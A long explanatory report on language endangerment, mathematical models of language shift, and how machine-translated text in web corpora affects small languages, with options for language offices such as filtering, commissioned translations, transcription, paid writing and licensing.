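Writing affects a language's grade only in the upper levels. If the speakers of a level 4 language stopped writing it but kept raising their children in it, the language would drop to 6a, which does not count as endangered. It would fall further only if children stopped learning it.

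Having a writing system does not guarantee that people will learn a language. *Oral to Web* (2026), which describes a project to record Bangladesh's smaller languages, reports that Chak, Koda, Kol and Pangkhua all have established writing systems but are still endangered.

### What predicts endangerment

The broadest statistical study covers 6,511 languages, of which 37% are losing speakers or have none left. In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) tested 51 variables that might explain a language's EGIDS level, including population, laws, schooling, land use and climate. They used part of the data to select the useful variables and the rest to check them. They also accounted for the tendency of related and neighbouring languages to be similarly endangered.

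The number of native speakers was the best predictor of endangerment, though some languages of Papua New Guinea with only hundreds of speakers, such as Neko and Mato, are not endangered. Languages were more endangered where there were more roads, where people spent more years at school, and where neighbouring languages were also endangered. Languages that bordered many others were less endangered, so contact with other languages does not seem to be harmful in itself.

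These are correlations, and some of the data are coarse. The schooling figures, for example, are national averages, which may not describe places where people speak a small language. Countries with a policy of supporting minority-language education did not have healthier languages overall, perhaps because many do little to carry it out.

The best model explained 34% of the variation in endangerment. None of the 51 variables measures internet use or translation software, so the results give no basis for attributing any of the remaining variation to technology. Roads are perhaps the nearest parallel to translation software, since they also make it easier to deal with outsiders, but young people can use roads to move away permanently.

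Bromham and colleagues forecast that language loss will at least triple within 40 years and that more than 1,500 languages could no longer be spoken by the end of the century. They based this forecast on the ages of today's speakers and whether children are learning each language. Most of the expected loss therefore follows from choices families have already made, usually before any software could translate their language.

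### A model of two competing languages

Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, reduced language shift to a single equation. Let $x$ be the share of a population that speaks the small language, and let $s$ be its status relative to its rival, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means equal status. Status here means the social and economic opportunities that a language gives its speakers. Then

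$$\frac{dx}{dt} = c\left[(1-x)\,s\,x^a - x\,(1-s)(1-x)^a\right]$$

The first term is the rate at which people switch to the small language. It grows with the share of people who could switch ($1-x$), the language's status, and the share who already speak it. The second term is the rate at which people switch away, which follows the same rule. The constant $c$ sets the speed of switching, and $a$ sets how strongly people prefer the language that more people speak.

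Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to records from 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. Some of the records were indirect, such as the share of Catholic masses held in Quechua, which they used to help reconstruct the language's decline in Peru. $a$ averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25. In the cases they plotted, $s$ ranged from 0.26 to 0.46.

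The two flows balance when $dx/dt = 0$. Dividing by $x(1-x)$ leaves

$$s\,x^{a-1} = (1-s)(1-x)^{a-1}$$

and rearranging gives

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/(a-1)}$$

This balance is a tipping point whenever $a$ is greater than 1, and the table uses $a = 1.31$. A language with a slightly larger share gains speakers until it takes over, while one with a slightly smaller share declines until nobody speaks it.

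| Status of the small language ($s$) | Share of the population it needs to survive |
|---|---|
| 0.48 | 56% |
| 0.45 | 66% |
| 0.40 | 79% |
| 0.35 | 88% |
| 0.30 | 94% |

A language that 70% of people speak would survive with a status of 0.45 and die out with a status of 0.40. Translation software that lowered its status from 0.45 to 0.40 would therefore cause it to die out.

Few minority languages are in that position. A language with a status below 0.5 needs more than half the population to survive, and one with 20% needs a status of about 0.61, well above its rival's. The model therefore predicts that most minority languages will die out with or without translation, and that a further loss of status would only make this happen sooner. At 20% of the population, a language loses speakers about 6% faster if $s$ falls from 0.45 to 0.44, and about a third faster if it falls to 0.40.

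Nobody has measured how much machine translation changes $s$, so these are illustrations, not estimates. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. An employer who relies on software may stop paying for bilingual staff, which would lower the status of the small language. But Islands Business' *Will Artificial Intelligence (AI) help or hinder the survival of minority languages* (2026) reports that the Italian novelist and interpreter Diego Marani expects AI to make learning any language unnecessary. If that happened, speakers of a small language would have less need to learn the dominant one.

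### How far to trust the tipping point

The threshold is very sensitive to $a$. With $s$ at 0.45, varying $a$ by one standard deviation in either direction gives thresholds from 59% to 97%. That range is far wider than the effect a language office would be trying to detect.

The fits also vary with the method. Isern and Fort (2014), in *Language extinction and linguistic fronts*, estimated $a$ at 1.98 for Quechua and 0.92 for Wales. The Welsh value reverses the forecast, because when $a$ is below 1 the balance becomes stable and both languages survive.

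The tipping point also fits poorly with history. If $a$ is above 1, a language that arrives with a handful of speakers should always die out, unless its rival has no status at all. Spanish in Peru and English in Wales began that way and became dominant. Conquest, settlement and schooling in the new language evidently had effects that a fixed status and a speaker count leave out.

### Models in which both languages survive

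Abrams and Strogatz assumed that each person speaks only one language and that everyone mixes with everyone else. The first assumption is badly wrong for Basque and Irish, since nearly all their speakers are bilingual.

Mira and Paredes (2005), in *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics*, added to the equation a bilingual group and a measure of how similar the two languages are. If the languages are similar enough, the smaller one can survive among bilinguals indefinitely. Seoane and Mira (2017), in *Modeling the life and death of competing languages*, describe a fit of this model to Galician and Spanish. The fit gives Galician a status of 0.46 and predicts that a bilingual group will last, though the data are compatible with very different final numbers.

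Bilinguals help the small language survive in some models but not in others. Seoane and Mira explain that much depends on whether other people count bilinguals as speakers of the small language, and so as a reason to learn it. If only monolinguals count as speakers, a language whose speakers are all bilingual attracts no one.

*Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies* (Louf, Sánchez and Ramasco, 2021) presents a model that fits most minority languages better because it separates learning a language from passing it on. In the model, adults can learn a second language but do not forget their first. Languages disappear between generations, when a bilingual dies and leaves a child who speaks only one of the two languages. The model also includes $q$, which measures how far bilinguals prefer the small language when they could use either.

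A short calculation from their equations shows what keeps a small bilingual community alive when nearly everyone else speaks only the dominant language. In each time step, a person has a probability $\mu$ of dying and being replaced by a child, and $c$ now measures how easily people learn a second language. For each existing bilingual, the community gains about $c(1-\mu)sq$ new ones and loses $\mu(1-s)$, so it grows only if

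$$c(1-\mu)\,s\,q > \mu(1-s)$$

In one of Louf and colleagues' examples, the small language has a status of 0.43, and bilinguals prefer it slightly ($q = 0.55$). With $\mu = 0.02$ and $c = 0.05$, the bilingual group gains 1.16 members per step for every 100 it has and loses 1.14, so the language survives in a small community. If bilinguals had no preference ($q = 0.50$), the group would gain only 1.05 and the language would die out at the same status. The example lies close to the line between survival and extinction, which makes survival look more delicate than it may be in a real community.

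Translation software would lower $q$ if it made bilinguals a little more likely to use the dominant language, which is a more plausible way for it to do harm than a sudden loss of status. But $q$ covers all use of the minority language, including conversation at home, and people could write much less in it without changing how they speak to their children.

Geography also matters, so an average for a whole country can be misleading. Louf and colleagues mapped the languages of tweets from 16 countries and regions. In Belgium, French and Dutch speakers live on either side of a clear border, while in Catalonia the two language groups are mixed almost everywhere. Their model can produce both patterns as stable outcomes. In another model, which Seoane and Mira describe, a language with a status of 0.45 died out when its speakers were scattered but replaced the competing language when they lived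 close together. In *Urbanity and the dynamics of language shift in Galicia*, Mussa Juane, Seoane and colleagues (2019) found that language shift stabilized sooner in the less urban parts of Galicia than in the more urban ones.

Policy can also change the outcome. Abrams and Strogatz point to Quebec, where laws, education and advertising raised the status of French and slowed its decline. When they let status respond to decline in this way, their model too had a stable bilingual outcome. But undoing a change may not restore the old situation. Louf and colleagues made the other language easier to learn in their simulated Belgium, then returned it to its original difficulty, and the border between the languages reappeared in a different place.

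### The trouble with a single number for status

People may respect a language in chapel, expect it at the village school and consider it useless for finding a job. A single $s$ averages over these attitudes. Researchers also usually choose its value to make the curve match past decline, so it includes the effects of migration, school policy and anything else that the equation omits. *Principles of parametric estimation in modeling* argues for building such models from quantities that have a concrete meaning and that researchers can measure independently.

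Estimates of prestige also depend on the model. *Bayesian parametric estimation shows the effects of social prestige and bilingualism* puts the prestige of Welsh at 0.013 and English at 0.194 for 1901 to 2001, a ratio of about 1 to 15. Abrams and Strogatz's figures imply a far smaller gap. The two models use different scales, so a change in prestige estimated with one cannot be used in the other.

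Status alone does not explain which language bilinguals use. *A behavioural model of minority language shift* notes that use of the minority languages is declining in the Basque Country, Ireland and Wales, even though schools there produce new bilinguals every year. The paper looks for an explanation in how bilinguals choose a language in each conversation. Two strangers who both speak Basque may talk in Spanish because neither knows that the other speaks Basque.

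Identity can help sustain a low-status language. *Identity-Based Language Shift Modeling* (Ammosov, Efendiev and Grenoble, 2025) models a population in which people can identify with one language and speak another. Both languages can then survive, and the number of speakers can rise and fall in cycles. In such a system, a ten-year decline might be part of a cycle, but the simulations show only that cycles are possible and are not fitted to a real community.

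None of these models includes translation software. Two recent papers bring AI into theories of language change, but both deal with variety within one language. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how writers who use the same AI system come to write alike, and *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) considers how AI text changes which words and constructions people encounter. Adding translation to a model of language shift would require deciding whether it affects a language's status, the preferences of bilinguals or the ease of learning, and no measurements exist for any of these effects.

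### Digital language death

A language can be healthy in the villages where it is spoken but almost absent from the internet. Kornai (2013), in *Digital Language Death*, estimated that 95.5% of languages would never establish themselves online.

Kornai assembled data on about 8,400 languages, including ancient and invented ones. The data covered the number of speakers, EGIDS level, Wikipedia size, spellcheckers, support from Apple and Microsoft, and text on the web. Kornai then picked clear examples of four classes:

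- thriving languages, such as English and Japanese
- vital ones, such as Slovak and Hausa
- "heritage" languages, such as Sanskrit, which scholars keep online but native speakers do not use there
- "still" languages, with no detectable digital life.

Statistical classifiers learned from these examples and sorted the rest. Hundreds of repetitions with different examples gave the same total to within about 0.4 percentage points.

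That small margin covers only the choice of examples. The "still" examples were languages without a Wikipedia, a spellchecker or any other resource on a long list, so the method partly assumes that a language without them is digitally dead. Kornai was also confident that the die-off was final, writing that "the deed is already done".

Translation software has since spread much further than Kornai expected. In 2013 Google Translate needed about a billion words in each language, which ruled out nearly all of them. Meta's 2026 system covers more than 1,600 languages. Google Translate added Breton in 2024, although Kornai's classifiers had put it in the heritage class. Most languages are still poorly served, however. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) covers 6,003 languages and counts more than 90% of them as digitally marginalised.

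Better software support does not mean that more people are using a language. *The Zeno's Paradox of `Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) sets out a scale of digital support in which machine translation is one of the things that can raise a language from "emerging" to "ascending". A company can therefore raise a language's grade by releasing a translation system, even if people use the language no more than before. This makes the scale unsuitable for testing whether translation helps or harms a language.

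Kornai's reliance on Wikipedia has a similar weakness today. To exclude template pages, Kornai counted only pages with at least one paragraph equivalent to 450 or more characters of German. Long machine-translated articles would also be counted, so an edition full of them could make a language look active online when hardly any of its speakers write there.

### Whether online use matters to a spoken language

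In Kornai's results, the best single predictor of a language's digital status was its EGIDS status, a measure of vitality in the ordinary sense. Languages that are weak offline rarely do well online, but many strong ones are also missing from the internet. These results only partly support the claim in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025), which cites Kornai as having demonstrated that digital vitality is largely separate from ordinary vitality.

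Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad, has nearly four million speakers and its own radio and television broadcasts. Its Wikipedia closed for lack of content and contributors, and a web crawl found three documents in the language. Mandinka, in West Africa, has over a million speakers, of whom fewer than 1% can read it. Neither language was endangered. Kornai expected about 2,500 languages to still be spoken in a century, ten times as many as would survive online.

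For languages with very little online writing, losing some of it could hardly reduce the number of speakers. Writing probably matters more in places such as Wales and the Basque Country, where nearly all speakers can read and write the dominant language and parents can choose between schools that teach in different languages. Books, jobs and websites in the minority language help make it seem useful to a child there.

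Kornai's Norwegian example shows that a written form can be much rarer online than its number of users would suggest, even without machine translation contributing to the gap. Norwegian has two official written forms, Bokmål and Nynorsk, and Bokmål has about seven times as many users. On Norwegian websites, Kornai found 62 words of Bokmål for each word of Nynorsk, even though public bodies publish in both. But Nynorsk is a written form, and most people who use it speak a local dialect, so its small share of online text is little evidence of whether they are changing how they talk.

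### Politics and technology

Gerald Roche, a political scientist who lived and worked on the Tibetan Plateau for eight years, thinks the debate about AI is mostly a distraction. *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI* describes Manegacha, a language that about 8,000 Tibetans speak in four villages. The Chinese state provides no schools, books, broadcasts, street signs or emergency services in Manegacha. Its speakers face discrimination from both the Han majority and other Tibetans, and they cannot organise to demand better.

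Roche argues that AI will make hardly any difference to communities like this one. A state that refuses to print schoolbooks in a language will not pay for software in it, and software would not end discrimination against the villagers or give them political rights.

The argument is directed against the hope that AI will save languages, but it applies equally to the fear that AI will destroy them. If exclusion is already pushing families towards Tibetan or Mandarin, a bad machine translator for Manegacha would add little to that pressure. Bromham and colleagues' findings partly fit this view, since governments are largely responsible for schooling and roads. However, four villages under an authoritarian state are a poor guide to Wales or Catalonia, where the small language has legal protection, schools and a public broadcaster. Technology could have a larger effect where politics is less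 hostile.

*From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a paper on Hakka, a Chinese language, draws on the linguist Joshua Fishman's idea that a language is used in particular settings, such as the home, school and workplace, and can disappear from them one at a time while it still has speakers. If a chatbot understands Mandarin reliably and Hakka badly, people who would have preferred Hakka have to switch to Mandarin. Each switch is small, but people now use AI in many of the settings where they study and work.

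The paper counts only the additional language switching that poor software causes as harm, since bilinguals often switch for their own reasons. A language office could measure this by giving bilingual volunteers the same tasks with two versions of a system, one good in the small language and one poor, and recording which language they choose. The paper does not measure whether people who use Mandarin with a chatbot also use it more with their children.

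Roche and the Hakka paper can both be right. Political exclusion may decide whether a language has schools and services at all, while poor software weakens languages that do have them. The Hakka paper changes what an office should worry about, since it attributes the pressure to poor software support for the small language. On that account, better translation and chatbots would relieve the pressure, even if they also gave people less reason to write.

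### Measuring what parents do

A language office can make a rough estimate without a value for $s$ by tracking transmission directly. It can ask parents which language they speak to their young children and how much the children reply in it.

Suppose that 80% of speakers' children learn the language, and that families are just large enough to replace themselves. For every 100 speakers today, there would be 51 after three generations. If machine translation lowered that share to 78%, there would be 47. The additional loss of 4 speakers is much smaller than the loss of 49 that would have happened anyway.

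A small effect would also be hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 78%, the office would need about 6,500 families in each of two surveys, which is more than many small languages have. A census that asks about children's languages could supply the numbers. Detecting a fall to 70% would take about 300 families in each survey.

As with a fall in writing, the office would need to compare the trend with the one in similar languages that gained translation later. It should also ask parents for their reasons before mentioning technology. If they talk about jobs and schools and never about what their children can read or do online, translation is unlikely to be a major cause. Parents may not recognise every influence on them, so their answers can't rule translation out.

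A language's EGIDS level would take too long to show an effect, since it typically drops when a whole generation has failed to learn the language. Enrolment in nurseries that use the language gives a yearly figure, but it also depends on how many places there are and how many children attend from families that don't speak the language.

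## Choosing what to do: filtering, new human text and limits on publishing

Few language offices can wait for evidence about parents and children before deciding what to do about the text. Filtering usually comes first, because it needs nobody's permission and works on text that already exists. Adding new human text takes money and speakers. Limits on publishing depend on other people, including companies that may not know the language exists.

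### What large corpora already remove

A filter for machine translation is worth building only if developers aren't already filtering it out of their corpora. Penedo and colleagues describe filters in FineWeb2 for duplicates, repetition, boilerplate and text in the wrong language, but no step that targets machine translation. One rule keeps a document only if it contains at least two of the language's most common words, and any fluent machine translation passes that. Some thresholds come from statistics on each language's Wikipedia, so a poor-quality edition can distort them. The team had a similar problem when English words appeared in some languages' lists of common words because the source texts, particularly Wikipedia, contained so much English.

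*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2 of the HPLT project's corpus. The project's software searches the code of each web page for tags that suggest machine translation and removes the text it finds this way. A classifier also labels each document by type, such as news or opinion. It labelled 3.3% of the English documents "machine translated", and users can choose to leave these out.

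The label is a rough guide. Across all types of text, the classifier averaged 77% on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms in the five languages it was trained on, and 66% in 11 others. Burchell and colleagues acknowledge that they remove only a limited amount of machine-generated text. A translation pasted into an ordinary page has no tag. For version 3, Oepen and colleagues retrained the classifier and labelled documents in 104 languages, which still leaves out many of the smallest languages.

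Both projects also publish versions of their data from before the final filtering. A language office can apply its own rules to these and perhaps recover native text that the general rules discarded. The extra work can be worthwhile, since in some of Penedo and colleagues' tests, a corpus that specialists had prepared for a single language produced a better model than FineWeb2 did.

### Ways to choose what stays

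For a language with a few hundred websites, the simplest filter is a list of trusted sites. Speakers look at five pages from each site and mark the site as native, machine translated or mixed. At two minutes a page, 300 sites take 50 hours. The list goes out of date when a newspaper installs a translation plug-in, so speakers should recheck the largest sites every year. It also favours established publishers. If the filtered corpus contains news and government notices but hardly any blogs or forums, the list is too narrow.

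Multi-way parallelism, which Thompson and colleagues used to study the whole web, can also serve as a filter. The builder searches a large multilingual collection for translations of each sentence and drops the sentence if it appears in, say, eight or more languages. This also removes human translations of the Bible and European law unless the builder exempts them. It misses a page that software translated only from Spanish into Galician, because the text appears in just two languages. The main accounts of FineWeb2 and HPLT describe no filter of this kind, so a builder would have to test it from scratch.

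A corpus builder can filter by date, because text that was online before any software could translate into the language must be human. But a crawl's date shows only when a page was copied. A 2025 crawl contains pages from 2009, so the builder needs an archive to find out when each page first appeared. Older crawls are not always cleaner. When speakers of 22 languages read samples for Burchell and colleagues, a document from Common Crawl's 2017–2020 snapshots was about half as likely to look unnatural as one from 2012–2014, probably because Common Crawl had become better at avoiding spam. A cut-off date also makes the corpus out of date, so it may lack words for things that everyone now talks about.

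A detector can score every page, but its false alarm rate in a small language is usually unknown until someone measures it there.

### What a filter throws away

Suppose a language gains 2 million native words and 8 million machine-translated words a year. A filter that catches 80% of the machine text and wrongly drops 10% of the native text discards 6.4 million machine words and 200,000 native ones. Someone who samples only the discarded text could miss the loss of a tenth of the year's native writing, because 97% of that text is machine-translated and the filter looks almost perfect.

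That tenth is unlikely to be a random selection. If dialect writing makes up 10% of native text, a filter could delete all of it and still lose only 200,000 words. Several ordinary rules lean that way:

- HPLT's version 2 discards a document if the language classifier is less than 50% sure of its label. A page on which people switch between Irish and English could fall below that.
- It also discards documents shorter than 500 characters, and those that average fewer than five words per segment. The first rule removes short poems and notices. The second would be hard on a language like Greenlandic, which packs a sentence into a few long words.
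- FineWeb2 used lists of distinctive words to clean corpora that a larger language had contaminated. The lists were too strict for some languages, such as English-based pidgins.

Penedo and colleagues partly fixed the last problem by keeping rejected documents whose web addresses contained the language's name, its code or a related domain ending. They also set the classifier's threshold separately for each language. A threshold of about 0.3 gave the best model for Swahili, while thresholds above 0.8 worked better for Arabic and Russian. Alastruey and colleagues found that good text in smaller languages tends to get lower classifier scores, so using one threshold for all languages discards too much text from the smallest ones.

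A stricter quality filter may not improve the model. Oepen and colleagues trained three Spanish models on equal amounts of text: documents with the lowest quality scores, documents with the highest, and a random selection. The lowest-scoring text gave a clearly worse model, but the highest-scoring text was not clearly better than the random selection, possibly because it was too uniform. The result was similar for French. A small language can afford to discard far less text than Spanish or French, which have hundreds of billions of tokens to choose from.

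The builder should test what a filter removes by running known native texts through it. A hundred texts each of standard prose, dialect, mixed-language conversation and learners' writing would be enough. If the filter removes 10 of the standard texts and 60 of the dialect texts, it is deleting a variety of the language, and the builder should relax it or exempt the sites where that variety appears. Flagging suspect documents is also better than deleting them, because developers can then decide how to use them.

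### Commissioned translations

Filtering may leave too little text to train a translation system. The usual remedy is a seed set, a few thousand sentences that professionals translate into the language. *Small Data, Big Impact* (Maillard, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of 6,193 English Wikipedia sentences translated into each of 39 languages. Translators generally completed 200 to 250 words an hour and earned an average of $25.80 an hour. If sentences average 20 words, translating the set into one language takes 500 to 620 hours and costs $13,000 to $16,000 in pay, before quality checks and agency costs.

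The team then trained small systems on parts of the set. The table gives average chrF++ scores.

| Training data | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| *27 languages with almost no earlier data* | | |
| 1,000 seed sentences | 12.6 | 13.9 |
| 3,000 seed sentences | 19.9 | 20.6 |
| All seed sentences | 22.9 | 23.7 |
| *12 languages with some earlier data* | | |
| Earlier data only (about 12,000 sentences) | 12.9 | 16.0 |
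| Earlier data and 1,000 seed sentences | 19.0 | 20.9 |

For the second group, adding a thousand good sentences to the 12,000 existing ones raised the score by 6.1 points. When the whole seed set was used, removing the earlier data lowered the score for translation from English by only 0.7 points.

The seed set still improved scores when combined with other techniques. The team trained one system on six small Romance languages, including Friulian and Sardinian, together with Catalan, Italian, Spanish and English. From English into the small languages, the system scored 31.8 without seed data and 45.8 with it. Back-translation raised those scores to 40.7 and 49.1.

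Gains are smaller when the starting model is stronger. In *SMOL*, Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) commissioned translations into 115 languages, 6.1 million words in all. One part is a set of 863 English sentences chosen to cover about 5,500 common words. Training Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the collection and an earlier word list raised its scores for translating from English by about four points on a similar scale. For languages that dedicated translation systems already supported, the gain was 1.9 points. Putting ten well-chosen examples in the prompt, instead of training the model, gave more than half of these gains. A language office could therefore improve the output of a commercial chatbot it cannot retrain.

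Translators may use machine translation, which would put machine output into the data a project trusts most. Caswell and colleagues told their translators not to use Google Translate, checked the translations for similarity to its output, and found few concerns. They had no independent way to check fluency in all the languages. A language model had also written the longer source documents, so some of the human translations start from machine-written text.

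The language that translators work from matters too. Speakers of K'iche', a Mayan language, for example, are more likely to know Spanish well than English. Alastruey and colleagues let translators work from any of eight widely spoken languages to produce a seed set of about 2,200 sentences in 109 languages. Linguists had written the original sentences in five languages, with notes on context, to cover 61 grammatical features such as politeness and causation. While building a separate test set, the team found that agencies working only from English produced worse translations at higher cost and failed to deliver much of what it had ordered.

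All these sets are still translations, so they consist of translationese. Maillard and colleagues warn that this makes them less effective for training systems to translate into the small language. The alternative is to pay speakers to write in their own language and translators to put the result into English, which costs more than paying for translation alone. But the system then learns to write from native text, and the originals can also go into the corpus.

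A seed set of about 120,000 words adds little to the size of a corpus, since it equals only 6% of what the example language's writers produce in a year. It can also feed the data loop, because a system that scores 23 produces poor translations, and someone may publish them anyway. A rising score alone therefore doesn't show success, and speakers have to judge whether the translations are fit to publish.

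### Books, broadcasts and paid writing

Most small languages have more native text on paper than online. Twenty-five books of 80,000 words hold 2 million words, as much as the example language gains in a year. Adding them to the corpus requires getting permission from rights holders, scanning the pages, converting the images to text and correcting the result. Conversion software often misreads accents and unusual letters, and it repeats the same mistake on every page. A sudden increase in words that no dictionary contains is a warning sign of such errors. Each book can be added only once, and old books may use outdated spelling.

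Radio is a larger source. People speak roughly 9,000 words an hour, so a station with four hours of talk a day broadcasts about 13 million words a year, more than the native and machine text in the example combined. If an experienced transcriber needs four hours for each hour of clear speech and earns the same as the translators, transcription costs about one cent a word, compared with 10 to 13 cents for translation at the rates Maillard and colleagues report. Transcription would still be cheaper than translation if difficult recordings doubled or tripled its cost.

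Speech recognition would cost even less, but it needs recordings with matching text to learn from. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked the public to read sentences aloud and gathered more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Recordings like these add no new text, since the sentences already existed, but software trained on them can transcribe archives. A recogniser tends to replace rare words with common ones, so corpus builders should label its transcripts as machine output until someone has corrected them.

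Paying for original writing gives people a new reason to write, which scanning and transcription do not. At the translators' pay and speed, another 2 million words a year would cost between about $206,000 and $258,000, though original writing could be faster or slower than translation. The money might go to local reporters, bloggers or writers of school reading books, through editors who know them.

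This measure is promising, but none of the studies described here tests whether such payments lead to lasting growth in writing. An office with more qualified applicants than grants could choose among them by lottery, then compare how much the winners and losers write a year after the money ends. It should also count unpaid writing, because if that falls as paid writing rises, the grants are mostly paying for work that people would have done anyway. Paying by the word tempts people to submit chatbot text, so it is safer to pay per accepted piece and to ask for subjects that only someone who was there could describe.

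### Tools that linguists write by hand

Some language software uses hand-written rules instead of learning from a corpus. A linguist lists word stems, assigns each to a class and writes rules for how endings attach and sounds change. In Northern Sámi, for example, *giehta* ("hand") becomes *gieđa* in the genitive. Software then combines the list and the rules into an analyser that recognises any regular form, even one that nobody has typed. Linguists and programmers in Tromsø, Norway, have built analysers and spellcheckers this way for several Sámi languages. The work takes years of expert labour but very little text, and bad web pages can't corrupt the result.

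Newer methods do not always improve on such tools. Pirinen, of the Arctic University of Norway, draws on experience with Finnish spellchecking to ask whether advances in language technology can worsen results for Uralic languages, the family that includes Finnish and Sámi. The paper appears in the proceedings of *The 10th International Workshop on Computational Linguistics for Uralic Languages* (2025).

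A Finnish noun has about 2,000 possible forms, most of which are rare in any corpus. A spellchecker that learned from frequency could plausibly mark a correct but rare form as a mistake and suggest a more common word. Writers who accept the suggestion then remove rare forms from their own text.

Oepen and colleagues report that, on sentence pairs like those in Kunz's grammar test, a small model trained only on Finnish preferred the correct sentence 95.6% of the time, compared with 86.1% for a much larger multilingual model trained on an older corpus. In English, the larger model was slightly ahead. The Finnish result shows that a bigger, more general system can be worse at the grammar of a particular language. It is not evidence for hand-written rules, because both models learned from text.

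An analyser also helps with filtering. If it recognises 95% of the words in known native text but only 60% of those on a web page, the page probably contains invented words, another language or a dialect that the linguists left out. The analyser won't catch a clumsy translation made of real words. It can also reject good writing, so its makers should test it on the same dialect and learners' texts as any other filter. A spellchecker also helps the incentive loop, because it makes writing easier for people who speak the language well but never learned to spell it.

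### Who controls the text

Communities that produce good text have to decide who may use it. Te Hiku Media holds its recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. The organisation looks after the data on behalf of the people who gave it and allows uses that benefit Māori. A community can use a licence like this to bargain with companies, for instance by requiring them to let speakers test a system before release or to share the finished model.

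The drawback is that developers who respect the licence get less good text, while the bad text stays freely available. If writers in the example language withheld half of their 2 million words, the machine share of what developers could collect would rise from 80% to 89%. Withholding text makes most sense when the community intends to build its own tools or could realistically reach an agreement with a company. If no company asks for access and the community builds nothing, the licence protects the text but does not lead to better software.

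Some publishers withhold text by accident. The HPLT corpus leaves out pages that a website's robots.txt file tells crawlers not to copy. For material from the Internet Archive, Oepen and colleagues combine every version of the file that the archive saved during a crawl, often over several years, so even a temporary block can exclude a page. A language office that wants its newspapers in the corpus should ask them to check this file. The check is free and can bring in more native text than a year of commissioned translation.

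### Labels on machine output

Labelling machine-translated pages would make much of the filtering unnecessary. A language office can ask public bodies and large websites to keep the tags that mark these pages, so that programs like HPLT's can find them. It can also ask them to translate pages only when a reader asks for a translation, so that crawlers find no saved copy.

Researchers who release machine translations on purpose face the same problem on a larger scale. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) describes about 4.8 trillion tokens of text machine-translated from English into 36 languages. The collection contains 153 times as much Irish text as HPLT 3.0 and 182 times as much Maltese. Simply combining the two Irish collections would produce a corpus that is over 99% machine translated.

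In five larger languages, including Danish and Portuguese, models trained on the released translations scored about 15% higher on standard tests than models trained on an equal amount of native web text. Idahl and colleagues caution that the quality of the English originals might explain all of the gain, and they did not test the smallest languages. In Norwegian, models trained on native text did better throughout at completing idioms and answering questions from the national broadcaster's quizzes.

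The team acknowledges that future translation systems may take in this text from the web and lose rare forms. It therefore labels the data as synthetic and recommends using it to supplement native text, not replace it. But the label is in the metadata, so it is lost when someone copies only the text. Corpus builders can still search for near-copies because the original collection is public. To check whether labels work, an office can pick a few distinctive sentences from labelled pages and look for them in the next release of each major corpus.

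### Holding back a translation system

The developer of a new system can also wait to release it until speakers approve it. In a sensible trial, the system translates a few hundred passages of the kind people would publish, and speakers who don't know which system produced them judge the results. The speakers should also time themselves correcting each passage and writing a similar one from scratch. If correcting takes longer, the system doesn't help writers, however well it scores.

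A serious objection to waiting is that some people need a rough translation today, such as a patient who can't follow the doctor or someone with an official letter to answer. A language office should not assume it knows better than they do. It may represent fluent, educated speakers who have little use for the tool, while learners and people with poor literacy would gain the most. Delay may also achieve little, because people can use an untested chatbot instead.

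A developer can avoid much of the conflict by treating translation out of the minority language separately from translation into it. Only translation into the language adds text to its corpus, which can lower the corpus's quality and compete with local writers. Developers of Sámi tools have released a rule-based system that translates from Northern Sámi into Norwegian, so that people who don't know Sámi can follow what Sámi speakers write. A developer could release translation out of the language at once, and either hold back translation into it or offer that only for private reading and speech.

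Any delay in releasing a translation system needs a deadline and a published standard. Otherwise a committee that keeps finding mistakes can block a useful system indefinitely. If people are meanwhile publishing the output of a worse system, the delay has failed and the better system should be released.

### Comparing the measures

The example language, with its 2 million native and 8 million machine-translated words a year, allows a direct comparison. If $s$ is the machine share, and a filter catches a share $Se$ of the machine text and keeps a share $Sp$ of the native text, the machine share after filtering is

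$$s' = \frac{s(1 - Se)}{s(1 - Se) + (1 - s)Sp}$$

With $s = 0.8$, $Se = 0.8$ and $Sp = 0.9$, this gives 0.16/0.34, or 47%. The last column repeats the earlier calculation of error build-up for a form that appears half as often in each model's output as in its training text.

| Measure | Native words (millions) | Machine words (millions) | Machine share | Long-run frequency of the form (native text = 100%) |
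|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 8.0 | 80% | 33% |
| Double native writing | 4.0 | 8.0 | 67% | 50% |
| Halve machine publishing | 2.0 | 4.0 | 67% | 50% |
| Filter | 1.8 | 1.6 | 47% | 69% |
| Double native writing and filter | 3.6 | 1.6 | 31% | 82% |

The filter lowers the machine share more than doubling native writing does, and it costs far less. But it also removes 200,000 words of native text, leaving a corpus of 3.4 million words, whereas paid writing adds 2 million words. Halving machine publishing lowers the share exactly as much as doubling native writing does, but it adds no new text.

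A lower share of machine-translated text does not guarantee a better model either. In the earlier invented example of a training test, 40 million machine-translated words helped the model about as much as 9 million native ones. At that rate, the 6.4 million machine-translated words that the filter removes would help as much as about 1.4 million native words, so deleting them would make the model worse on average, even if it protected rare forms. A builder should therefore run the training test before deleting anything.

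Filtering changes what a model learns from, but it doesn't affect the incentive loop, because the translated pages that take readers from writers stay online. Paying writers acts on both loops by diluting the machine text and restoring some of the reward for writing. Withholding machine translation into the language could also act on both, though nobody has measured its effect on writers.

| What the office has found | Where to start | What this leaves unsolved |
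|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated pages fill the corpus, but people write as much as before | Trusted sites and page tags | Readers still come across the bad pages |
| Little machine text, and few people writing | Paid writing, with transcribed broadcasts for the corpus | The other reasons people stopped writing |
| Plenty of native text that developers don't have | Crawler access, scanning, or a licence agreement | Machine text already in the corpus |
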